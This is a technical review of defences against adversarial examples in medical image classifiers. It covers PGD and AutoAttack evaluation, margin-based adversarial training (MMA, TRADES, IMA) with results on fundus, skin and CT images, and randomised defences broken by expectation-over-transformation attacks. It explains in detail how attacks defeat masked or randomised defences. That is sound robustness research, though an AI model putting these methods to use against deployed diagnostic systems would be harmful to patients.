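# Margin-based and stochastic-gradient defences against adversarial examples in medical imaging, and their clinical validation

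## Adversarial examples and how a defence is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In medical imaging, the input is a scan, a microscope slide or a photograph of the retina (a fundus image), and the model is usually a neural network that assigns it a diagnosis. Margin-based defences aim to move the network's decision boundary, the surface where its output changes, further from each image. Stochastic-gradient defences add randomness to the input or the network, so that an attacker who calculates how best to alter the image gets a different result on each run. Researchers developed most of these defences on photographs of everyday objects.

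In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on 75,397 fundus images to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes) serious enough to refer. The undefended classifier was 91.03% accurate on unaltered test images. An attack that could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, nominally one grey level in an ordinary 256-level image file, reduced its accuracy to 0.00%.

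The actual change may have been even smaller. Ma and colleagues rescaled their pixel values to between −1 and 1, and on that scale one grey level is 2/255. If they set the budget after rescaling, the attack changed each pixel by half a grey level, which is finer than an 8-bit image file can store. The finding holds either way, because an attacker allowed a full grey level can also make any change allowed under the smaller budget. But papers often omit the pixel scale, which leaves the budget ambiguous by a factor of two.

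### The budget and the attacker

Write x for an image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. An adversarial example is an image x + δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 the attacker can change every pixel by up to four grey levels. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change one pixel value by half the range from black to white, or a great many by imperceptible amounts.

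The difference between the L2 and L∞ norms grows with image size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and changing each by one grey level gives an L2 length of about 1.5. The same change on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives an L2 length of about 0.2. An L2 budget set for small photographs therefore allows a much smaller change to each value when spread evenly over a larger medical image.

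The usual budgets for photographs come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set them at 8/255 (L-infinity) or 0.5 (L2) for small photographs and at 4/255 (L-infinity) for ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs. They used values already common in the literature, assuming that no change within the budget should alter the true label. This is safe to assume for a picture of a horse, but not for an image in which the diagnosis depends on a few pixels.

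A threat model also states what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole network and can compute exactly how its output responds to each pixel. A query-only attacker can submit images and read the scores that come back. A no-query attacker has to build adversarial examples against another network and hope they also fool the target. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, consider the query-only and no-query settings closer to clinical practice, although most of the medical attack papers they reviewed assume white-box access. White-box testing is still reasonable because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one.

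### One step of PGD

Training a network means adjusting its internal weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Projected gradient descent (PGD) leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

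new x = Π [ x + α · sign(∇L) ].

The gradient ∇L lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is outside the budget back to the budget's limit.

For example, three pixels might have original grey levels of 120, 87 and 200, with a budget of four levels and a step size of two. If earlier steps have brought them to 123, 84 and 202, and the gradient there is +0.03, −0.002 and −0.0001, the signs are plus, minus and minus, so the next step gives 125, 82 and 200. The first two pixels are now five levels from their original values, one over the budget, so the projection moves them back to 124 and 83. The third is back at its original value, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The attack then recomputes the gradient at the new image and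 repeats, typically for 20 to 100 steps, often from a random starting point inside the budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a cruder attack that takes a single step as large as the whole budget.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This was too optimistic, at least for PGD as people actually ran it.

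### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which the evaluator can choose badly. The other is the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient approaches zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class. Computer arithmetic then rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. A designer can multiply all the network's output scores by a large constant to make the attack fail in this way, without changing any of the network's decisions or making it safer. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence appears to succeed because it hides useful gradients, although the errors within the budget remain.

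AutoAttack is their remedy, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune:

- a version of PGD that starts with a step of twice the budget, halves it when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm with a different loss, which divides the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's by a gap between other scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect;
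- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and searches at random with up to 5,000 queries per image.

A defence gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 published models, nearly all defended and none with random components. They measured lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one model, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13. In the most extreme case, a model for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes) kept 89.48% accuracy under the improved PGD with cross-entropy, but 0.00% under the same algorithm with the rescaling-proof loss.

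AutoAttack is still the usual test in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench, which scores its entries with AutoAttack, as the most widely used standard benchmark in the field. But *RobustBench* admits only classifiers that give the same output every time, which excludes randomised defences. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack drove nearly all undefended photograph models below 10% accuracy, so it cannot rank them. It also notes earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. AutoAttack's rescaling-proof loss needs the third-highest class score, and the targeted form needs the fourth, but a network that answers only "disease" or "no disease" has just two scores. Anyone who reports an AutoAttack figure for such a network must have adapted the attack, and should explain how.

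AutoAttack is also the same for every defence, whereas a tester designs an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defence under test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a well-known checklist for testing defences (adapt the attacks, vary them, and check that they have converged) and presents AutoAttack as the field's response to it. The ensemble varies the attacks and checks convergence automatically, but the tester still has to adapt them to the defence. Croce and Hein themselves proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence.

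### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the basic defence, and many of the others are variations on it. Mądry and colleagues express it in one formula:

minimise over θ: E [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ to an image that makes the loss L as large as possible. E is the average over images and their labels. In the outer minimisation, the designer chooses the network's weights θ to make this average worst-case loss as small as possible. In practice nobody solves the inner problem exactly. Instead, each round of training runs a few steps of PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels.

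If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss small for every image, no permitted change could fool the network. An approximate maximum doesn't guarantee this, because PGD may have missed a more damaging change. Still, this training method has held up better than most defences. Croce and Hein list the original CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues with a reported accuracy of 47.04% under attack at 8/255, which AutoAttack reduced only to 44.04%. The same network scores 87.14% on unaltered images, so attacks can still make it misclassify about half of the images it otherwise gets right.

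### Measures of success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the attacker is permitted to make. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. The figure that papers report as robust accuracy is the share of images on which their particular attacks failed. True robust accuracy can only be the same or lower, so a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is.

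Accuracy alone is a poor measure in medicine, where one answer is often much more common than the other. Suppose 60 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung. A program that always answers "no finding" is 94% accurate but useless. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, is 0%, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 100%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50%, which is no better than chance.

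Unlike all these figures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on where the designer sets the threshold for calling an image diseased. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray model had a clean accuracy of 93.99% but an AUC of 61.25%, so it was a weak classifier even before any attack, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

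Each of these measures can also be calculated under attack. An attack that makes diseased images look healthy lowers sensitivity, and one that makes healthy images look diseased lowers specificity. Robust accuracy combines these two errors into one figure, although they are very different for a patient.

### An undefended classifier under attack

Dong and colleagues ran the standard attacks on medical classifiers under the same conditions. Their main network was ResNet-18, a smaller member of the same family as the network in the opening case, trained without any defence. They trained on 960 of the 1,200 fundus images in Messidor, a public dataset. The skin images came from the 2017 dataset of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). For two-class classification, clean accuracy was 71.3% on Messidor and 64.9% on ISIC. The table gives the accuracy (%) under attack at three L-infinity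 budgets.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Messidor, 1/255 | Messidor, 4/255 | Messidor, 8/255 | ISIC, 1/255 | ISIC, 4/255 | ISIC, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | White-box | 47.1 | 27.9 | 24.2 | 41.5 | 35.7 | 34.5 |
| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 21.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| AutoAttack | White-box | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Square Attack | Query-only | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.1 | 15.6 | 2.9 |
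| PGD made on another network | No-query | 47.5 | 27.9 | 10.4 | 59.1 | 35.3 | 21.2 |

AutoAttack reduces the fundus classifier's accuracy from 71.3% to 12.8% when it can change each pixel by up to one grey level (1/255), and to zero at four levels. Accuracy is lower when the diagnosis is split into Messidor's four grades of retinopathy, starting at 50.0% and falling to 6.7% at one grey level.

In some of the other entries, PGD overestimates robust accuracy. On the skin images, it leaves 12.5% accuracy at 4/255 and 12.8% at 8/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because the larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows. PGD therefore missed some adversarial examples, which AutoAttack confirms by reducing accuracy to 1.6%. On Messidor at 1/255, Square Attack lowers accuracy more than PGD does, even though it uses only the network's outputs and PGD has full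 access to the network. The step size is probably the cause. Dong and colleagues used steps of 1/255 throughout, so at a budget of 1/255 each step is as large as the whole budget, and PGD jumps between the edges of the allowed range. If this network had been defended, a tester who used only PGD would have wrongly credited the defence with eight or nine percentage points of accuracy.

The attack in the no-query row is milder, but it still cut fundus accuracy to 10.4% at 8/255. Dong and colleagues built those images against MobileNetV2, a different and lighter network.

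Messidor leaves only 240 images for testing, so the sampling error on clean accuracy is about six points either way. The classifier is also wrong on more than a quarter of unaltered images, which makes it far from ready for clinical use. The same pattern appears on other datasets. On chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, PGD at 1/255 cut the AUC of the survey's undefended network from 71.0% to 23.3%, well below chance, meaning the network tended to score healthy images above diseased ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on five sets of small biomedical images, including tissue slides, retinal scans and breast ultrasound. Models that relied on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse, fell to a balanced accuracy of 0%.

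Researchers generally agree that an undefended medical classifier fails under a competent attack. They know less about how well defences work in medical imaging. Adversarial training also improves the medical results in the survey, but researchers chose the field's methods, perturbation budgets and attacks using photographs. It remains unclear whether robustness achieved on photographs carries over to scans, slides and fundus images, and what evidence, from which patients and against which attackers, would justify a hospital or regulator in relying on it.

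## Margin-based defences

Plain adversarial training applies one perturbation budget to every training image, although some images lie much closer to the decision boundary than others. If an image closely resembles those of another class, the full budget may turn it into a true member of that class, and the network then learns from a wrong label. If an image is far from every other class, the same budget may be too small to have any effect. Margin-based defences work instead with the distance from each correctly classified image to the boundary, which is its margin:

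m(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y.

An attack on a correctly classified image x can succeed only if its perturbation budget is at least the image's margin, m(x). Robust accuracy at a budget ε is therefore the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a margin above ε.

### Input margin and score margin

Many papers also use "margin" for the difference between the score a network gives the correct class and the highest score it gives any other class. This score margin is easy to compute, but it is measured in units of score rather than pixel values, and it can be large even when the input margin, the distance defined above, is tiny.

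Suppose an image has two pixel values, x = (3, 4), and a linear classifier predicts "disease" when the score w·x + b is positive. With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. An attacker limited by L2 distance lowers the score fastest by moving x in the direction opposite to w. Each unit of distance lowers the score by 5, the L2 length of w, so the L2 margin is 20/5 = 4, and x reaches the decision boundary at (0.6, 0.8). Under the L-infinity norm, the attacker can lower both pixel values by the same amount, and each unit lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so the L-infinity margin is 20/7, or about 2.86.

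Now let w = (3000, 4000) and b = −24,980. The score at the same point is still 20, but the L2 margin is only 20/5000 = 0.004.

The mismatch is worse for real images because they have many more values. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If its score is 5, the usual conversion to a probability gives 99.3%. The absolute values of the weights add up to about 1,505, so the L-infinity margin is 5/1,505, or 0.0033. One grey level is 0.0039, so changing every value by one grey level can reverse the classification despite its 99.3% probability.

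### Large-margin losses

Deep networks have no such exact formula. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, note that computing the input margin of a deep network is intractable, whereas its score margin is easy to compute. They approximate the input margin by treating the network as linear around the image:

distance to the boundary with class i ≈ |f_y(x) − f_i(x)| / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖*

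Here f_y and f_i are the scores of the correct class and of a rival class i, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values. The starred norm is L2 when the attacker's norm is L2, and L1 (the sum of absolute values) when the attacker's norm is L-infinity. For the linear classifier above, the formula gives the exact margins, 20/5 in L2 and 20/7 in L-infinity.

Elsayed and colleagues use a training loss that penalises each image by how far it falls short of a target margin. With a target of 5, a correctly classified image 4 from the boundary adds 1 to the loss. A misclassified image 4 from the boundary adds 9, because it is 4 on the wrong side and the target is 5 on the right side. An image that already has a margin above 5 adds nothing. They also apply the loss to the network's hidden layers, measuring distance in the layer's values instead of the pixels.

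Having a gradient inside the loss slows training. To reduce computation, the method holds the denominator constant when updating the weights, and on ImageNet it uses only one rival class. With these shortcuts, training takes 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy. The reported gains over common baselines under adversarial perturbation are up to 21% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 14% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet, but these tests came two years before AutoAttack.

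The approximation can also be badly wrong when the score is curved. For example, the one-dimensional score g(x) = 1 − x² has a boundary at x = 1. At x = 0.1 the score is 0.99 and the slope is −0.2, so the formula gives a distance of 4.95 to the boundary, when the actual distance is 0.9. The same can happen wherever a network's scores level off around an image, because the small gradient there makes the estimated margin large even if an adversarial example is nearby.

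### MMA and TRADES

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding, Sharma, Lui and Huang published in 2020, finds the decision boundary with an attack instead of a formula. A 2023 patent, *System and method for max-margin adversarial training*, describes generating a first adversarial example, then searching along the direction from the original image to that example for a point where the network's prediction changes.

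MMA then trains the network on that boundary point, using the image's correct label. The correct class and a rival class have equal scores there, so a weight update that raises the correct class's score above the rival's moves the boundary further from the image in that direction. Each image has its own perturbation budget, which grows with its margin up to a cap that the user sets.

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, does not estimate margins at all. It divides the errors under attack into images that the network misclassifies even when unaltered, and images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the boundary. The latter are exactly the images whose margin is too small. To reduce their number, TRADES penalises any difference between the network's output on an image and its output on an attacked copy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins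 for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, write the loss for one image as

−log p_y(x) + β · KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p(x) ).

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities and p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two lists of probabilities differ, and β sets its weight in the loss. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image and 0.6 on the attacked copy. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31. With β = 5 the loss is about 1.66, and nearly all of it comes from the drop in probability under attack, even though the network still classifies the attacked copy correctly.

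Wang and colleagues used several of these methods to train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 48.10% with TRADES and 44.90% with plain adversarial training, while accuracy on unaltered images was similar. The TRADES network misclassified 16% of the unaltered images, and AutoAttack found adversarial examples for another 36%, so more than a third of the images had a margin of 8/255 or less.

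Two newer methods adjust the training without estimating margins. In *Adversarial training method with adaptive attack strength*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) measure how much the network's outputs differ between unaltered and attacked images, and adjust the strength of the training attack accordingly. Under AutoAttack, their method scored 1.50 to 3.35 percentage points higher than plain adversarial training on three benchmark datasets. *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training improves trade-off between natural accuracy* (2026) builds on existing methods, including TRADES, and mainly improves their accuracy on unaltered images.

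### How IMA trains a network

*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) applies the margin idea to medical images. IMA stores an estimated margin for each training image. Each estimate starts at the same small expansion step, which the user can set to the margin cap divided by the number of epochs (passes through the training set).

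In each epoch, the network first classifies a batch of unaltered images. For each image it classifies correctly, IMA runs 20 steps of PGD, using the image's estimated margin as the budget, and checks the prediction after each step. If the prediction never changes, IMA ignores the altered copies. If it changes between one step and the next, the decision boundary must cross the line segment between those two altered images. IMA bisects this segment ten times to locate the crossing to about a thousandth of the segment's length, then trains on that point with the original label.

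The loss for a batch of n images is

L = [ (1 − β)(L₀ + L₁) + β L₂ ] / n.

L₀ is the total cross-entropy on the unaltered images the network misclassifies, L₁ the total on those it classifies correctly, and L₂ the total on the boundary points. The developers set the weight β, which is separate from the β in TRADES, to 0.5 in their main classification tests. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 increased accuracy at an L2 perturbation budget of 2 from 43.29% to 50.96% but slightly reduced clean accuracy.

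IMA updates the estimates after each epoch by running the same search again. If it finds a boundary point, the new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the distance to that point. For example, an estimate of 0.10 with a boundary point at 0.06 becomes 0.08. If the boundary is still at 0.06 after the next epoch, the estimate shrinks to 0.07. If training has moved the boundary out of reach, the search finds nothing and the estimate grows by one expansion step. Because the estimate shrinks only halfway, the attack budget stays slightly larger than the last distance found, so the attack can usually still reach the boundary and produce a training point.

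No estimate can exceed the cap, which the developers set by eye at the noise level where they can barely recognise the objects in the images. This is a doubtful rule for a scan, since a small lesion can disappear long before the lungs become unrecognisable. They also suggest stopping training when clean accuracy on a validation set falls too low. Estimates grow by at most one step per epoch, so stopping early has the same effect as a lower cap. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy at an L2 budget of 2 was 11.46% after 10 epochs and 47.62% after 60.

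### Results on COVID-19 scans

The main medical test used 2,482 CT images from hospitals in São Paulo, 1,252 of them positive for COVID-19. The developers trained a modified ResNet-18 on 2,022 images and tested it on 400, half of them positive. They attacked each network with 100 steps of PGD, once with each of two losses, and measured perturbation budgets in the L2 norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the network takes three colour channels, a budget of 5 spread evenly changes each value by about 3.3 grey levels, or about 5.7 with one channel.

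The comparison also included DDN, which uses 100 iterations to search for each adversarial example; FAT, which stops the training attack early; and GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images that PGD can push over the decision boundary in fewer steps. The table shows accuracy (%) at each L2 budget.

| Training method | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.75 | about 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
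| Plain adversarial training, budget 10 | 93.50 | 92.25 | 89.50 | 83.50 | 53.50 | 0 |
| Plain adversarial training, budget 20 | 95.25 | 25.50 | 20.00 | 21.50 | 22.50 | 3.00 |
| Plain adversarial training, budget 30 | 85.25 | 6.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 23.00 |
| IMA | 91.25 | 90.25 | 87.75 | 83.25 | 57.00 | 0 |
| MMA | 89.00 | 88.50 | 84.25 | 80.00 | 57.50 | 0 |
| DDN | 90.25 | 88.50 | 84.75 | 78.75 | 59.75 | 0 |
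| FAT | 90.00 | 88.00 | 81.50 | 64.25 | 16.00 | 0 |
| GAIRAT | 92.50 | 88.25 | 72.50 | 50.25 | 12.50 | 0 |
| TRADES | 97.25 | 12.75 | 10.25 | 11.00 | 19.75 | 48.75 |

IMA does much better than no defence, but plain adversarial training with a budget of 10 scores slightly higher than IMA at every level up to 5. IMA leads it only at level 10, by 3.5 points. With 400 test images, each score in this range has a sampling error of about four or five points either way, so the test cannot distinguish IMA from plain adversarial training at its best setting, and barely distinguishes it from MMA and DDN.

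The right budget for plain adversarial training is hard to find. Raising the training budget from 10 to 20 lowers accuracy at a test budget of 5 from 83.5% to 21.5%. IMA did well even with a cap of 30, because the cap only limits how large its margin estimates can get. Its developers found that 10 lies just below most of the estimated margins, and they suggest using the estimates to choose a budget for plain adversarial training. They conclude that plain adversarial training, which takes much less computation, should be good enough for this application once the budget is right. On this dataset, IMA may be most useful for choosing that budget.

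The TRADES scores are not a fair measure of the method, because it had a maximum training budget of 30, at which plain adversarial training also failed, and nobody tried it at 10. Dong and colleagues' benchmark is a better source for medical comparisons of adversarial training methods.

The same row also casts doubt on the attack. TRADES accuracy rises from 10.25% at a budget of 3 to 48.75% at 30, but true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. The 100-step PGD attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 38.5% of the test images at a budget of 30. It may also have missed some for the other networks.

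On photographs, how IMA compares with MMA depends on MMA's cap. At an L2 budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, IMA kept 20.50% accuracy, compared with 15.61% for MMA with a cap of 1 and 28.56% with a cap of 2. With the cap of 2, MMA's clean accuracy was about four percentage points lower than IMA's.

### Segmentation and landmark detection

A segmentation network outlines an organ or lesion by labelling every pixel, so its output can be partly right. To define a boundary between correct and incorrect outputs, IMA's developers counted a segmentation as correct if its Dice index was above 60%. The Dice index is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. They applied IMA to nnU-Net, a network that configures itself for each dataset, and tested it on single slices of 3D scans, again with 100 steps of PGD in L2. The only other defence they tested was plain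 adversarial training, at three budgets per organ. The table gives the average Dice index (%) at one of the middle or higher attack budgets for each organ.

| Organ | 3D scans in test set | Attack budget | No defence, unaltered | No defence, attacked | IMA, unaltered | IMA, attacked | Best plain adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 3 | 15 | 80.0 | 2.2 | 75.4 | 55.8 | 53.4 |
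| Hippocampus | 35 | 10 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 49.1 | 41.1 |
| Prostate | 5 | 20 | 74.3 | 13.9 | 66.8 | 55.4 | 45.8 |

IMA's advantage over plain adversarial training is clearer here than on the COVID-19 scans. But the heart and prostate results come from three and five scans, respectively, and slices from one scan resemble each other, so the hippocampus result is the most informative. The heart result also depends on the averaging method. When the developers pooled all voxels (3D pixels) from the test scans instead of averaging over images, plain adversarial training scored higher than IMA at the largest budget (58.90% versus 56.33%).

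The developers later extended the approach to landmark detection, in which a network locates anatomical points instead of assigning classes. The extension defines the margin through the training loss instead of a class boundary, so it can work for any task with a well-defined loss. As in IMA, each training image gets its own level of noise.

### How far to trust an estimated margin

When an attack finds a point on the decision boundary, the distance to that point is only an upper bound on the true margin. If IMA finds a crossing at a distance of 0.06, there may be another at 0.03 in a direction that PGD never tried. IMA raises its margin estimate when the search finds no crossing, but a failed search does not prove that the margin exceeds the perturbation budget. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction.

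Wang and colleagues show how this goes wrong on a single CIFAR-10 image. Ordinary PGD stopped making progress after its 14th step and had not changed the network's prediction after 50, so the image looked safe. A version with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded at the 15th step. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2024) identifies another cause of failure. Many attacks try to reduce the score margin, which is a difference of two terms. If the gradient of one term dominates, it can push the attack in a poor direction. Even AutoAttack misses adversarial examples that other attacks find. The attack in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) succeeded more often than AutoAttack on most of the robust models in its comparison.

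On the COVID-19 scans, about a sixth of MMA's estimated margins were above 30, yet MMA's accuracy at a budget of 30 was zero. IMA's developers take this as proof that MMA overestimates margins. But the estimates came from training images and the accuracy from test images, so part of the gap may be due to the network performing better on images it was trained on.

IMA can also overestimate margins. Its developers describe each estimate as the radius of a ball that expands around an image until it meets a ball from another class. With few training images in a space of many thousands of dimensions, there may be no image of another class positioned to stop the expansion. They interpret the gradual fall in clean validation accuracy during training on photograph datasets as a sign of this problem.

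They also offer a theoretical argument for training on boundary points. At the boundary between two classes, the network gives both classes the same probability. The argument assumes that the two classes' boundary points are spread along it in the same way, so that each point from one class has a matching point from the other. With two classes, the loss on such a pair is −log P₁ − log P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the class probabilities at that spot. The loss is smallest when the probabilities are equal. For example, it is 1.386 at 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.427 at 0.6 and 0.4. Training on the boundary points therefore keeps the boundary in place, which the developers call an equilibrium.

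The argument depends on the two distributions matching. If there are three boundary points from the first class for every one from the second, the loss is smallest at P₁ = 0.75, and the boundary shifts towards the second class's images. The developers argue that it stops shifting once the distributions match. But they do not prove that training reaches this state, and a boundary that has stopped moving does not necessarily give the largest possible margins, especially for new patients. They describe IMA as a heuristic not derived from any theory.

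The case for IMA therefore depends on its test results, and a weak test is a particular risk for a margin method that uses the same kind of attack to estimate margins and to test the finished network. GAIRAT, which measures distance in PGD steps, illustrates this risk. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it had the highest accuracy of six existing methods under 100-step PGD, at 54.81%, and the lowest under AutoAttack, at 33.35%. They replaced the step count with a score margin, the gap between the probability of the correct class and that of the most probable other class. In combination with TRADES, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.40% to 50.60%. The score margin was a better guide to which images needed attention, although it is not a distance in pixels.

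IMA's developers checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 1, IMA's accuracy was 41% under SPSA and 39.80% under PGD, which gives no sign of masking. But they ran SPSA on only 100 images from each of three non-medical datasets and on none of the CT images.

The CT and segmentation scores above come from PGD alone. The developers added AutoAttack in a later revision of their paper. In the abstract of a 2023 SPIE paper, they also report the best robustness among the methods they compared on four public medical datasets. The developers ran all these tests themselves, and no independent team appears to have repeated them or designed an adaptive attack against IMA.

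## Randomised defences and stochastic gradients

A network trained by a margin-based method always gives the same answer for the same image. A randomised defence changes the image or the network on each run, so an attacker who calculates the gradient once gets only a noisy sample. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls such gradients stochastic.

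Stochastic gradient descent, despite its similar name, is the procedure used to train almost every neural network, not a defence. Its noise comes from using a small random batch of training images for each weight update. This noise stops when training ends, so it doesn't make the finished network harder to attack. Networks learn well from noisy gradients because the errors in individual steps largely cancel over many steps, and the same cancellation helps an attacker who uses the noisy gradients of a randomised defence.

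### Where the randomness goes

The best-known randomised defence resizes and pads the image at random. For a network that normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, it resizes the image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, places it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331, and fills the rest with zeros. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position.

Other methods add noise to the pixel values or to the network's layers. *Output Randomization* (2021) describes one of these, random self-ensembling, which adds noise to several layers and combines the predictions from several runs. Stochastic activation pruning instead sets some units in each layer to zero at random and scales up the rest. A defence can also choose at random among models, as in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example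 Defenses* (2020) examines another method, which blends the image with other images.

### Averaging out the noise

Suppose the true gradient at one pixel is 1, and each run adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging m independent runs reduces the standard deviation to 10/√m, so with 400 runs it is 0.5, half the true gradient. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single run gives the right sign 54% of the time, and the average of 400 runs gives it 98% of the time.

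Expectation over transformation (EOT) applies this averaging at every step of an attack. If t is one random draw of the defence, such as one size and position for the image, the attacker estimates the gradient as

∇ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/m) · [ ∇L(f(t₁(x)), y) + … + ∇L(f(t_m(x)), y) ].

Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and the range of possible random draws, but not which draw the defence will use. The attacker looks for a single altered image that fools the network on most draws, and so doesn't need to predict the one used.

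Stochastic activation pruning's developers had tested it only with attacks that took one step along one noisy gradient. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients from ten runs at each step, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 (about 4/255) and to 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255).

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) tested random resizing by optimising each altered image against a small, fixed set of patterns, each a combination of image size and position. It claimed that the defence held "even under this very strong attack scenario". With one ImageNet network, the defence kept 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. The paper described an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran one by drawing new patterns at each step, and accuracy fell to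 0.0%, even though they counted the attack as successful only if the network misclassified the altered image on all ten runs. The images from the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns and did not work against others.

A large number of possible draws is therefore not much protection, because EOT needs only a representative sample of them. It broke random resizing without trying all 12,528 patterns at every step. Iterative attacks also defeated the combinatorial ensembles in their developers' own tests. The developers attributed this to networks so shallow that the attack could encounter every combination of models. They expected a network of 25 or more layers to have too many combinations for that, but EOT would not need to encounter them all.

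### Signs of gradient masking

Stochastic gradients are one form of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues describe two others. Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values, and others run so many calculations in sequence that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control. Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on one of these three forms. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and the seventh partially. The other two defences both used types of adversarial training.

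They also list results that should make a reader suspect masking:

- a one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps;
- an attack without access to the gradient does more damage than one with full access;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images;
- random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none;
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

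In each case, the stronger attacker does no better than the weaker one. This is impossible if both attacks work properly, because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker. A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs, so the tester must also run an adaptive attack. They must design it after the defence is final, and design a new one if the defence changes.

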